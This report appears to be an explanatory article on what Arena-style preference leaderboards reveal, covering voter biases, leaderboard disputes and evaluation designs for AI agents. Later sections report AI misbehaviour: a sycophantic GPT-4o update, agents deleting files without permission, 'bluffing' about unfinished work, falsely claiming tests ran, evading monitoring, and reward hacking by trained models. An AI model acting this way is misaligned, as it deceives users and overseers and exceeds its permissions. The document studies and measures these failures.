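Predicting preferences from the features achieved 67% of the improvement over guessing that a full preference-prediction model achieved. In another dataset, people had explained their choices, and 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one feature present in that pair of answers, compared with 33.3% for features picked at random from those not present. This is better evidence than a plausible list of traits alone, though people don't always know why they prefer something.

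The finding about refusals shows why a developer should read examples before acting. Many of the refusals were appropriate responses to harmful requests, and voters chose unsafe answers instead. A developer who saw only the 31-point penalty might train the model to refuse less and make it more dangerous.

Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 such votes and used the data to train a reward model, which predicts human preferences and helps train chatbots. The reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing, and its other abilities didn't suffer. Reversing the votes also changed the ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, and the scores of 16 of the 30 models changed by at least 50. Like the factuality weight, reversing these votes reflects a decision about what the ranking should reward.

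### Confidence and citations

Voters can't easily check most claims, so they may rely on signs that an answer is trustworthy, such as a confident tone. When Findeis and colleagues tested principles from Inverse Constitutional AI on about 5,000 Arena votes, the answer that took a definitive stance without nuance won 57% of the battles where this principle applied. They also cite Hosking and colleagues, who found that people sometimes favored an assertive answer over a truthful one.

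Voters don't always prefer the more definitive answer. In PRISM, where people discussed values and controversies, it won 49% of the time. Movva and colleagues found that asserting a definite opinion lowered an answer's win rate there by 8 points. So a developer can't conclude from Arena's votes that a chatbot needs to sound surer about everything.

Presentation may sway experts less than non-experts. Findeis and colleagues used Feedback Forensics on 10,000 pairs that both groups had judged. The strength of the preference for verbosity was 0.30 to 0.32 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for an AI judge, GPT-4 Turbo. Replacing human voters with that judge would have made the bias toward long answers slightly worse.

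In search, citations are another sign of reliability. Miroyan and colleagues found that answers with more citations won more often, with a coefficient of 0.209. They then used an AI pipeline on about 800 conversations to check whether the cited pages supported the claims. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, so voters seem to have rewarded citations almost regardless of whether they supported the claim.

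Answers that cited technology sites, blogs or social media were more likely to win, while those that cited Wikipedia were more likely to lose. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers and suggested two explanations. Wikipedia articles are often too long and broad for a specific question, and they can be out of date for questions about recent events, such as sports news. If outdated articles are the reason, a developer should make the model search for newer sources when a question needs them, rather than remove Wikipedia from all answers.

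### Which features cause votes?

A feature can predict votes, meaning that answers with it win more often, without causing them. It causes votes if adding it to an answer, with everything else unchanged, makes people more likely to choose that answer. All the coefficients and strengths above are evidence only of prediction, because they come from answers that models happened to write, and those answers differ in many ways at once.

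The coefficient for one feature can partly reflect the effect of another. When LMSYS ran a regression that controlled only for formatting, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. It dropped to 0.031 when LMSYS added length, because answers with lists also tend to be longer. Adding a feature that nobody has measured could shrink the coefficient for length in the same way. Findeis and colleagues warn that quite different sets of principles may explain the same votes equally well.

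Developers can test whether a feature causes voters to prefer an answer by changing only that feature and asking people to choose between the original and the edited version, without telling them which is which. The two versions should appear in random order, and someone should check that the edit didn't alter the facts. Since both versions come from the same answer, differences in the models' abilities can't affect the result.

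In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Rating accuracy separately made the language models better at judging it, but didn't significantly improve the crowdworkers' evaluations, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the errors.

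Testing whether voters reward length requires at least two kinds of edit. Cutting an answer usually removes information as well as words, so either could explain a loss of votes. Padding a short answer with sentences that add nothing changes only its length. If the padded version wins, voters are rewarding length itself. If padding makes no difference but cutting loses votes, they value the content, and using style control to adjust for length would wrongly remove the content's effect.

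To test how confidence affects votes, a developer could add a phrase such as "I'm not certain" to some correct answers and some incorrect ones. Voters who judge answers well should penalize the phrase less, or even welcome it, when the answer is wrong. To test the effect of citations, the developer could replace a relevant link with an irrelevant one and leave the text unchanged.

If the effect is large, a few hundred decisive votes are enough. The edits should cover many different prompts, though, because an effect found on ten questions about cooking may not hold for legal advice.

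Even if a feature causes voters to prefer an answer, that isn't enough reason for a developer to add it. For example, if voters choose answers with irrelevant links as often as answers with relevant ones, a model can win votes by citing sources that don't support its claims.

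## Does a higher ranking mean a better model?

A developer who trains a model to win votes may raise its score without improving the model. Goodhart's law describes this problem: a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. A developer can also raise a score without any training, by testing many versions privately and publishing only the best result. Both concerns became prominent in April 2025, when critics accused Arena of favoring large companies, Meta promoted a special version of its new model, and OpenAI withdrew an update that users had seemed to like.

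### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) drew on 2 million Arena battles and 243 models from 42 developers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. It concluded that Arena's practices gave a few large companies an unfair advantage. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on Arena. They first contacted Arena in November 2024, after noticing that one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer battles than its rivals.

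To find unreleased models, researchers used a script to collect 5,800 battles between January and March 2025, and asked the models who had trained them. From answers such as "Llama, trained by Meta", they linked 64 codenamed models to ten organizations. The method is approximate, since a model can be wrong about its origin. Arena's experimental routers, for example, said they were ChatGPT.

The table sets the main findings about access beside Arena's reply.

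| Subject | Singh and colleagues | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Private tests | Before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 unreleased models on the main leaderboard and 16 more on the one for images. Google had 10 on the main one. | Any developer could test as many models as Arena had capacity for. Cohere had tested nine since January 2025. |
| Disclosure | An unstated policy let selected companies test many variants and publish only the best. | The policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. |
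| Share of data | OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%. Fully open-source models received 8.9%. | Open models received 40.9%. |
| Frequency | On one day, a single Google or OpenAI model could appear in 34% of battles. Reka's highest rate was 3.3%. | The best models appear more often, whoever makes them, to improve the experience for users. |
| Retired models | 205 models had almost stopped appearing, but Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. | Arena would mark retired models explicitly. |

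The dispute over open models is mostly about definitions. Arena's figure includes open-weight models such as Llama, which anyone can download but under more restrictive licenses. The revised paper lists these models separately, at 29.7%. Together, the two groups received 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

The 34% figures are uncertain. GPT-4.5's is based on 34 of 100 battles on one day, so the true rate could have been anywhere from about 25% to 44%. Comparing companies by their highest daily rate also favors those with many models, because they have more chances of getting an unusually high one.

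Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish the score of every variant and to limit how many each company could test, for example to three at a time. Arena still reports the results of these tests privately.

Private tests also give developers prompts, which may be more useful than the score for fixing a model. A developer that runs its own model receives every prompt Arena sends to it, but one whose model runs on another company's servers may have to ask Arena for the data and could get only 20% of it. When Cohere tested three variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

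Retiring models can distort the scores of those that remain. Singh and colleagues simulated battles among four models, mostly on one task in the first period and mostly on another in the second. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. When the researchers retired D after the first period, B kept its earlier wins over D but did not face it in the second period, when most battles were on the task where D was stronger. As a result, B ranked too high. The simulation had only four models with extreme differences, so the effect on Arena is probably much smaller.

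### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a developer enters ten identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1500, and each copy gets 3,000 votes. Singh and colleagues give the standard error of a score from n votes between equal models as:

standard error = 347.4 / √n

For 3,000 votes, this is 6.34 points. The ten scores will therefore scatter around 1500 by chance. The highest of ten such scores lies, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the true value:

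1.54 × 6.34 = 9.8 points

If the developer publishes only the highest score, the model will appear to score about 1510 points. On November 22, 2026, an extra 10 points would have moved the tenth-ranked model up to fifth. With 1,000 votes per copy, the published score would be 17 points too high.

New votes reduce the inflation because the chosen copy's earlier luck doesn't carry over to them. If Arena keeps the old votes and adds 3,000 new ones, the expected inflation falls from 9.8 points to 4.9. After 27,000 new votes, it is about 1 point. Counting only the new votes would remove the expected inflation immediately.

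Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures are inconsistent, with about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena objected that the researchers had arbitrarily chosen the spread between variants, which determined the result. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The standard error above implies a gain of about 14 points for 50 identical copies, so Arena's estimate is reasonable for variants that are equally good.

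Real variants differ, and choosing the best one is a sensible way to develop a model. If the true ratings of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, the highest measured score will be about 32 points above the variants' average. About 29 of those points reflect a real advantage with voters, and the other 3 are luck. Singh and colleagues count the whole gain as bias, whereas Arena argued that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Arena is right if the developer releases the variant that won. But that variant is better only at winning Arena votes and may be worse at something Arena doesn't measure.

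The researchers also tested the effect on Arena itself by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped and said that the researchers had originally left them out. The revised paper includes them, at roughly ±20 points each, so chance could easily explain a 17-point difference. The experiment still shows how a developer could gain several places by publishing the higher of two such scores. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, a gap slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

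Arena said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label a score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after release. This rule would not apply to the ten copies in the example. Even if it did, about 6 of the 10 extra points would remain after 2,000 new votes if the old votes still counted.

### What improved after training on Arena data

Singh and colleagues also tested whether a company could use Arena data to raise its score. They trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps. Arena conversations made up 0% of the training data for the first version, 30% for the second and 70% for the third. The rest came from Cohere's own examples of instruction following, mathematics, code and tasks in several languages.

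The test was ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena. GPT-4o judged each version's answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The widely quoted gain of "up to 112%" is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%, or 26 percentage points. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a static test without human votes, so the experiment gave no evidence about scores on the live site. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a correlation among ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on data from the same source as the test.

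Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, barely changed. Singh and colleagues took this as a sign that the improvement was specific to Arena. But practice at answering users' questions probably wouldn't teach a model much law or chemistry, so the model may have learned Arena's quirks or become better at answering people in general. To find out which, the researchers could have asked people to compare the three versions on prompts from another service.

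Some Arena prompts repeat from month to month, so a developer who has earlier prompts already knows part of the later test. This makes it easier to learn Arena's quirks. In 197,217 Arena conversations with Cohere's models, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, the model ranked second on Arena, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the version on Arena wasn't the one people could download. Meta's announcement attributed the score of 1417 to an "experimental chat version", a detail that Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, says he missed at first.

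Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles so that people could read the answers. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. With style control, it fell from second to fifth. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when Arena added it.

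In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also said it was changing its policies to prevent such confusion. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test sets and blamed early technical problems for the uneven quality people noticed. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

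A developer who chose Maverick because of its Arena rank would have received a different model from the one ranked. However, Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* lists the released version as 15th of 101 models at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks. Neither Arena rank would have shown that it did poorly on a test of understanding long stories, where it answered 28.1% of questions correctly at 120,000 tokens, compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

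The difference between second and 32nd place suggests that tuning for preference can greatly change a model's rank. It doesn't show that the tuning made the model worse at other tasks. Testing for that would require running both versions on the same benchmarks, and Meta had released only one of them.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

Developers can run into the same problem with feedback from their own users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

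OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its checks. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which assess qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, changed how the model used memory, and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial in separate tests, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

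Before the release, OpenAI ran its usual automated tests, with generally good results. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users received the new version. These users seemed to like it, judging by measures that included ratings, usage patterns and side-by-side comparisons much like Arena's battles. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

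The ratings may have accurately measured what users liked. Someone may enjoy an answer that supports their decision to quit a job and discover only weeks later that the advice was bad. A vote given immediately after reading can't reflect that. A larger A/B test would have measured the same immediate reaction more precisely, so it probably wouldn't have helped.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, allow concerns about a model's behavior to block a release even when A/B tests look good, and give more weight to experts who spend time talking with the model. It is unclear from OpenAI's account how much the new ratings signal contributed, because the company described the account as an early assessment and did not report results from training the same update without that signal.

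### Combining votes with explicit checks

Preference data can still improve models if developers also check for faults that votes miss. The best evidence is about image generators and comes from *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026), by Ban, Hsu and colleagues, who all work at Arena. They trained a reward model on about 5 million Arena votes to predict which of two images people would prefer, then used its predictions to train the image generators FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4.

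Training on predicted preference alone kept raising the reward, but the images soon stopped improving and then got worse. Even at its best, the new version of FLUX.2-dev won only 50.7% of comparisons with the original, according to an AI judge. The new version of Ideogram 4 won 26.6%.

The successful method also used rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria:

- **Requested content:** an AI model answers yes-or-no questions about whether the image contains what the user asked for. The 10,000 training prompts had 182,000 such questions.
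- **Unwanted additions:** a second list penalizes things the user didn't ask for, but only if the prompt calls for a literal result. An open-ended request for a country road can still produce a road with flowers.
- **Known tricks:** the researchers read 205 failures and found that the model often added garbled text or made drawings look like photographs. Detectors for these faults cancel any positive preference reward for the image.

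The detectors never add to the reward, so the model can't raise its score just by passing them. When Ban and colleagues instead gave a bonus for passing, the win rate of FLUX.2-dev fell from 63.5% to 52.6%. For the final version, they averaged the changes learned in two training runs, one with the detectors and one without.

In live votes on Arena, FLUX.2-dev's score rose from 1133 ± 14 to 1202 ± 13. A 69-point lead means people would prefer the new version about 60% of the time. Ideogram 4's score rose from 1204 ± 4 to 1224 ± 13 after the researchers trained it without the detectors but with an extra reward for legible text. The first gain is far too large to be chance, and the second is probably real too.

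The votes were essential to this result. Training FLUX.2-dev only on the questions about requested content produced a win rate of 36.6%. With the first two rubrics, increasing the number of votes used to train the reward model from 10,000 to the full set raised the win rate from 53.7% to 64.2%. The votes don't have to come from Arena, since the complete method reached 62.6% with PickScore, a public reward model, compared with 66.0% with Arena's.

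These win rates are somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported only the best of five checkpoints from each run and chose it using the same prompts on which they measured the win rates. The live votes don't have this problem, but they come from the same platform as the training votes, so they show that Arena's users prefer the new images, not necessarily that a design studio would. In the earlier dispute about training, Arena had rejected ArenaHard as evidence that its data could raise live scores. With these votes, its own researchers have now shown that the data can do so, at least for images and in combination with rubrics.

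In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) applied a related idea to web applications. During training, a simple program tried out each finished application with randomly chosen likely actions, such as clicking buttons and typing in text boxes. A reward model trained on people's votes then scored a recording of the session without seeing the code.

The new model wrote 35.7% less code than a model trained with a reward based only on the code, and 88.5% of its applications built successfully, compared with 81.3% of the other model's. A reward based on reading code can encourage a model to write more of it, whereas the new model's reward depended on what the application did.

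Arena announced a gain of 50 Arena points from this training, but that figure is an estimate rather than a live score. In comparisons scored by an AI judge calibrated to Arena's data, the trained model's win rate was 6.7 percentage points higher than the original's, and Chi and colleagues converted this difference into points. The comparisons covered only applications that worked, so the estimate leaves out any benefit from fewer failures. Its accuracy also depends on the AI judge continuing to agree with people after the training changed the model's style.

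### Do rankings agree with other measures?

Preference scores match some tests much better than others. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports benchmark results for ten models that AI agents had trained, including scores on a newer version of ArenaHard, which uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The rank correlation between ArenaHard and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, works out at 0.78. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it is only 0.18. One model came first of the ten on MMLU-Pro and ninth on ArenaHard. Both correlations are very uncertain with only ten models, but a developer can't assume that a gain on one test will carry over to another.

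Votes that disagree with a benchmark aren't always wrong. *Computer Agent Arena* collected 2,201 votes on 12 AI agents that operate computers, and the resulting ranking differed greatly from those of fixed benchmarks. Voters cared mainly about whether an agent had done the task correctly. They also preferred agents that communicated with the user and corrected their own mistakes, even when the agents completed similar amounts of work. The study found problems that fixed benchmarks had missed, such as agents forgetting information during long tasks.

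In other cases, voters miss problems that matter. Preference and factuality were only weakly correlated on Arena, and a person who sees only an agent's final result may not know how the agent produced it. In October 2026 Arena published an Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest-scoring models. Of these, only Opus 5.5 was in the top ten of the text ranking in late November. Even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or reported checks they had not run. A user who believed such a report could easily have voted for that model.

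## Which evaluation designs give developers results they can act on?

To catch a model that reports checks it never ran, someone has to look at what the model did as well as what users preferred. Several evaluation designs record more than an Arena vote does, but most are good at only one or two of the developer's three tasks: finding where a model fails, how it fails, and whether a change fixed the failure.

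| Design | Where? | How? | Did a change help? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version against new | By slice, with enough votes | No | Yes | Thousands of votes for small changes |
| Written reasons and marked errors | Yes, down to a single step | Yes, if voters notice | Only with a follow-up test | Voters' time |
| Rubrics | Yes | Only for faults on the list | Yes | Writing and checking the criteria |
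| Reading lost battles | No | Yes | No | Skilled readers' time |
| Signals from agents' work | By type of task | Roughly | Yes | A site with many users |
| Counts of specific failures | Partly | Yes | Yes | Thousands of sessions, because failures are rare |
| AI judges | Yes | Unreliably | If the change is large enough | Regular checks against people |

### Old version against new

Developers can learn most directly whether a change helped by having people choose between answers from the old and new versions. The developer fixes a set of prompts in advance, has both versions answer each one, and shows the answers in random order without labels. Changes in what users ask and errors in other models' ratings then can't affect the result.

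Developers can collect extra votes on the topic they tried to fix, then weight the results by each topic's share of normal traffic. If legal questions make up 5% of requests, 1,000 votes drawn in proportion would include only 50 on legal questions. The developer can instead collect 500 votes on legal questions and 500 on everything else. If the new version wins 56% of the legal votes and 50% of the others, its win rate on normal traffic is 0.05 × 56% + 0.95 × 50% = 50.3%.

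Everything around the model has to stay the same too. Arena tested 21 combinations of coding models and harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) and found that the choice of harness could change the cost significantly even when success rates were similar. A developer who updates the model and the harness together won't know which caused a difference.

This design needs many votes when the improvement is small, since confirming a 52% win rate takes about 4,900 decisive votes. It also doesn't show why a model won or lost. And if the developer keeps adjusting the model until it wins on the same prompts, the model may improve only on those, so the final comparison needs new prompts.

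### Written reasons, marked errors and rubrics

A platform can find out more about each loss by asking the voter what went wrong. *BrowserArena* did this for agents that use the web. People submitted their own tasks and compared two agents, as on Arena, but they also gave feedback on each agent's individual steps. This feedback showed that agents had recurring problems with solving captchas, closing pop-up banners, and going directly to a web address. The researchers then built a set of tasks for each problem and found that models handled these problems in different ways.

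The second stage matters because marks from live use can't easily measure how common a fault is. An agent that never encounters a captcha can't fail at one, so its lack of recorded failures may be luck. Giving every agent the same captcha tasks lets the developer compare their failure rates and rerun the tasks after a fix.

Asking voters to mark errors and write reasons for their choices slows them down, and they can't mark an error they haven't noticed. They may also invent a reason afterwards for a choice they made on impulse. A platform can limit the burden by asking only a random sample of voters, and an expert can check some of the marked answers for errors the voters missed.

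A rubric replaces the question of which answer is better with specific questions, such as whether the answer cites a real law or states which country it applies to. HUMAINE's five questions do this coarsely, but narrow yes-or-no criteria are easier to act on because a category like "task performance" can cover many different faults.

Rubrics are also efficient for comparing versions. Suppose the old version cites only real laws on 400 of 500 prompts and the new version does so on 425. The results changed on 55 prompts, of which 40 went from fail to pass and 15 from pass to fail. McNemar's test uses only the prompts whose results changed:

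z = (40 − 15) / √(40 + 15) = 3.4

Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated samples would give a z-score of only 2.1, because it would ignore that both versions answered the same questions. The test also gives the developer 15 prompts on which the new version is worse.

Rubrics can cover situations that users rarely create, but they only detect faults that someone thought to include. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tests models with 904 scenarios in six categories, including honesty, manipulation and scheming. The scenarios, which human raters confirmed were realistic, put models under pressure through conflicting instructions, simulated tools and demands that escalate over several turns. Scores in the different categories tended to rise and fall together, so the six scores may not identify six separate problems.

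### Reading lost battles

Developers can discover unexpected faults by reading the battles their model lost. If a fault occurs in 10% of losses, a random sample of 30 will contain at least one example about 96% of the time. Estimating how common the fault is takes more reading. With 100 losses, the estimate is accurate to within about 10 percentage points at worst.

The developer needs to compare losing answers with a sample of winning ones, because a feature that is common in losses may not have caused them. If 30% of losing answers begin with a long disclaimer, but so do 30% of winning answers, removing the disclaimer may not help. Some "both bad" battles are also worth reading.

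Arena sells access to this kind of material through AI Evaluations, a service it introduced when it was still called LMArena. The service offers in-depth evaluations based on users' feedback, representative samples of the feedback data, and guaranteed delivery times. According to Sacra, it also tests unreleased versions of models.

A representative sample is much more useful to a developer than a score, because it allows comparison of answers that won with answers that lost. But the features LMArena listed don't include written reasons for votes, so customers still have to work out why an answer lost. Constantin reported in June 2026 that annualized revenue from the service had reached $100 million. Labs evidently find the results worth paying for, although the revenue doesn't show how often they led to a successful fix. Arena therefore also earns money from companies it ranks. LMArena promised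 to evaluate all models by the same method, regardless of commercial interests.

### Agent Arena: measuring the work itself

Comparing two agents side by side is slow, because each may work for an hour and change dozens of files. In Agent Arena, the agent ranking that Arena launched on June 4, 2026, users give one agent a real job, such as debugging a program or analyzing a company's finances. Arena then measures what happens instead of asking users to vote between two results.

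The method treats an agent as a set of components, including the orchestrator (the main language model, which decides which tools to call), any helper models, the tools, the system prompt and the harness. For each session, Arena draws the components at random and independently, though so far it has varied only the orchestrator. As in a drug trial, random assignment gives each model jobs of about the same difficulty on average, so differences in outcomes beyond what chance would produce are due to the model.

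At launch, Arena combined five signals:

| Signal | What Arena measured |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user's last click on a task was "approve" or "disapprove" |
| Praise versus complaint | Whether messages of explicit praise outnumbered explicit complaints |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it |
| Bash recovery | How many more commands the agent needed after its own mistake caused one to fail (Bash is a program for running typed commands) |
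| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that doesn't exist |

A developer can tell roughly how an agent fails from a low score on one signal. An agent that calls nonexistent tools needs different training from one that ignores corrections.

Bash recovery had the same flaw as the original Steerability signal, because it gave agents no credit for avoiding mistakes. Random assignment couldn't correct this, since the score covered only sessions with a failed command, and the model influences how often commands fail. Suppose agent A makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 commands and needs an average of two more commands to recover from each, while agent B makes 1,000 mistakes in as many commands and needs an average of 1.5. B would get the better recovery score, although it failed ten times as often.

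On October 12, Arena replaced Bash recovery with Bash reliability, which counts failures per command. In the example, A's failure rate is now 1% and B's is 10%. Arena also began using an AI judge to decide whether a command had failed because of the agent. Its earlier rules had sometimes counted correct tests and empty search results as failures, and had missed errors hidden in chains of commands. Many models' scores changed, which shows how much a seemingly objective signal depends on its definition.

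### How Agent Arena estimates a model's effect

For each signal, Arena estimates how much better or worse the outcome is with a given model than with a baseline:

effect of model m = average outcome with m − average outcome with the baseline

The baseline is usually a model drawn from the whole list with equal probability. Some models appear in more sessions than others, so a plain average over all sessions would give the frequent ones too much weight. Arena uses a self-normalized estimator, whose standard form for the baseline is:

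baseline average = Σ wᵢYᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Yᵢ is the outcome of session i, and wᵢ is the baseline probability of choosing the model in that session divided by the site's actual probability of choosing it. Dividing by the sum of the weights, rather than by the number of sessions, keeps the result within the range of the outcomes.

Suppose model A runs in half of the sessions and models B and C in a quarter each, with success rates of 80%, 70% and 60%. The plain average across sessions is 72.5%. The baseline weights the three models equally, so it is 70%. Each model's effect is its difference from that baseline, which is +10 percentage points for A, 0 for B and −10 for C.

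Arena calculates a 95% confidence interval for every effect. It gives recent sessions more weight to keep the ranking current as new models arrive. It averages the effects for the separate signals to produce the overall score.

A model's score depends on which other models it is compared with. If a fourth model with a 90% success rate joined the example, the baseline would rise to 75% and A's effect would fall from +10 to +5, although A had not changed. The overall score also combines different kinds of measurement, so an overall effect of +12% doesn't mean that the agent completes 12 more tasks in every hundred.

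Comparing two versions this way takes many sessions. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 70% to 72% with the usual 80% power takes about 8,100 sessions per version. Agent Arena had 160,480 tasks in one week around its launch, but only 17.5% of them, or about 28,000, involved writing code. Spread evenly over 49 models, that would be about 570 per model per week.

### Breakdowns by task and cost

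Arena, which also ranks agents by type of task, added a comparison of quality with cost in August 2026. It calculates cost from real sessions, because a model with low prices can still be expensive if it takes more steps or its users need more turns to get what they want. The table shows some of the results Arena (2026) published for August 13. The words in brackets are settings for how much effort a model puts into reasoning.

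| Model | Overall effect | Median cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (High) | +12.19% | $1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5 (High) | +12.01% | $2.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Max) | +11.95% | $3.31 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol (xHigh) | +10.86% | $1.38 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | +7.61% | $0.38 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna (xHigh) | +4.28% | $0.04 |

The table compares Claude Opus 5 at two settings, High and Max. Max cost 86% more per task than High and scored no better. Anthropic could act on this result, for example by making the model stop sooner at Max on tasks where further reasoning doesn't help.

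Arena replaced the percentages with index scores on November 18 and published separate indexes for coding, knowledge work and chat. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), as of November 22, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 did score higher at a higher effort setting. It scored 1380 at Max, for $8.60 per task, and 1315 at High, for $4.71. GPT-6.1 Sol scored only 9 points more at Max than at Medium, but Max cost $2.13 instead of $0.80 and took three times as long.

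The separate signals can also show where an overall lead comes from. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Coding Index by 107 points but came second in task completion, 8 points behind Claude Sonnet 5.5. Its lead must therefore come mostly from the other coding signals, which are praise, steerability and Bash reliability. A customer might reasonably choose Sonnet, since the median task cost $8.38 with Sonnet and $33.11 with Fable.

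### Counting specific failures

Agent Arena's signals still rely heavily on what users notice. Arena found that agents sometimes left part of a job unfinished and presented the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". If users believe the bluff, it can raise the agent's score, as it can when users vote.

Arena's Alignment Index measures such failures directly in its 90,000 sessions. Arena's *Product Changelog* lists three signals: unauthorized actions, false attribution (crediting something to a source it didn't come from) and deceptive completion. Scores improved from one generation of models to the next. The three signals are more useful to a developer than the combined index. An agent that deletes files without permission may need stricter limits on its tools, while one that falsely claims to have run tests may need a program that checks its claims against the log.

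These failures appear to be rare. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), an independent study for the research organization Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring. In one session, an agent asked to convert a set of tests deleted one it couldn't get to work, then reported the conversion as done.

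If a failure occurs in 2% of sessions, the Alignment Index's average of 3,300 sessions per model would yield about 67 examples of it. Developers would have enough examples to read and sort, and enough sessions to estimate the failure rate to within half a percentage point. To confirm that a fix had halved the rate to 1%, they would need about 2,300 sessions with each version of the model.

False alarms are a serious problem when failures are rare. Zhang's study used AI judges with detailed criteria because nobody could read thousands of long sessions. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of the other sessions. If 2% of sessions contain a failure, the judge flags 2.8% of all sessions, and about a third of those contain no failure. Developers should therefore read the flagged sessions before they change anything.

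凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test of how agents respond to dangerous requests, which Arena added on December 3, 2026. Arena took 735 requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave them to 15 open-weight models in a sandbox without internet access. It ran each request five separate times on each model, and other AI models judged whether the tested model had helped.

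The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The MiniMax model complied at least once in five runs with 68.3% of the requests. If it had been equally likely to comply with every request, it would have done so with 1 − 0.558⁵ = 94.6% of them. It therefore failed more often on certain requests, and MiniMax could identify those requests and use them in training.

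The results also suggest where in a session to intervene. Models that began by calling a tool complied in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% for those that began by writing a reply. In 29.5% of cases, a model refused only after taking some action. A developer could test whether requiring a written reply first makes an agent safer, but the difference might arise because models write a reply first when they have already recognized the danger.

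### AI judges in place of voters

AI judges make most of these designs cheaper. Arena's own version is AutoEval, which it introduced in July 2026 to score new models before enough people have voted. Arena trained a reward model on millions of votes for this purpose. AutoEval then works in four steps:

1. It samples prompts and answers from recent battles.
2. The new model answers the same prompts, and its answer replaces one of the original two.
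3. The reward model scores both answers and converts the difference into a probability, such as a 70% chance that people would prefer the new model's answer.
4. Arena combines these partial votes with the human votes on other models and fits its usual ranking.

The whole process takes less than an hour. Developers can also choose the prompts, so they can use AutoEval to look for weaknesses in narrow topics with few human votes.

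To check the scores, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score models released later. The rank correlation with human votes was above 0.98, and most scores fell within the confidence intervals of the live scores. Wide differences in quality among the models can inflate that correlation, so how often AutoEval picks the better of two models is more informative. It did so more than 90% of the time when the real gap was over 10 points, and every time when the gap was over 15.

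This accuracy is impressive, because confirming a 10-point gap with direct votes would take about 9,500 of them. But using more prompts can't correct a bias in the reward model. Arena lists several difficulties, including changes in users' expectations, ties that may mean two good answers or two bad ones, and programs whose quality depends on more than the code. A model trained on such scores may also learn to raise them without improving, as Ban and colleagues' image generators did.

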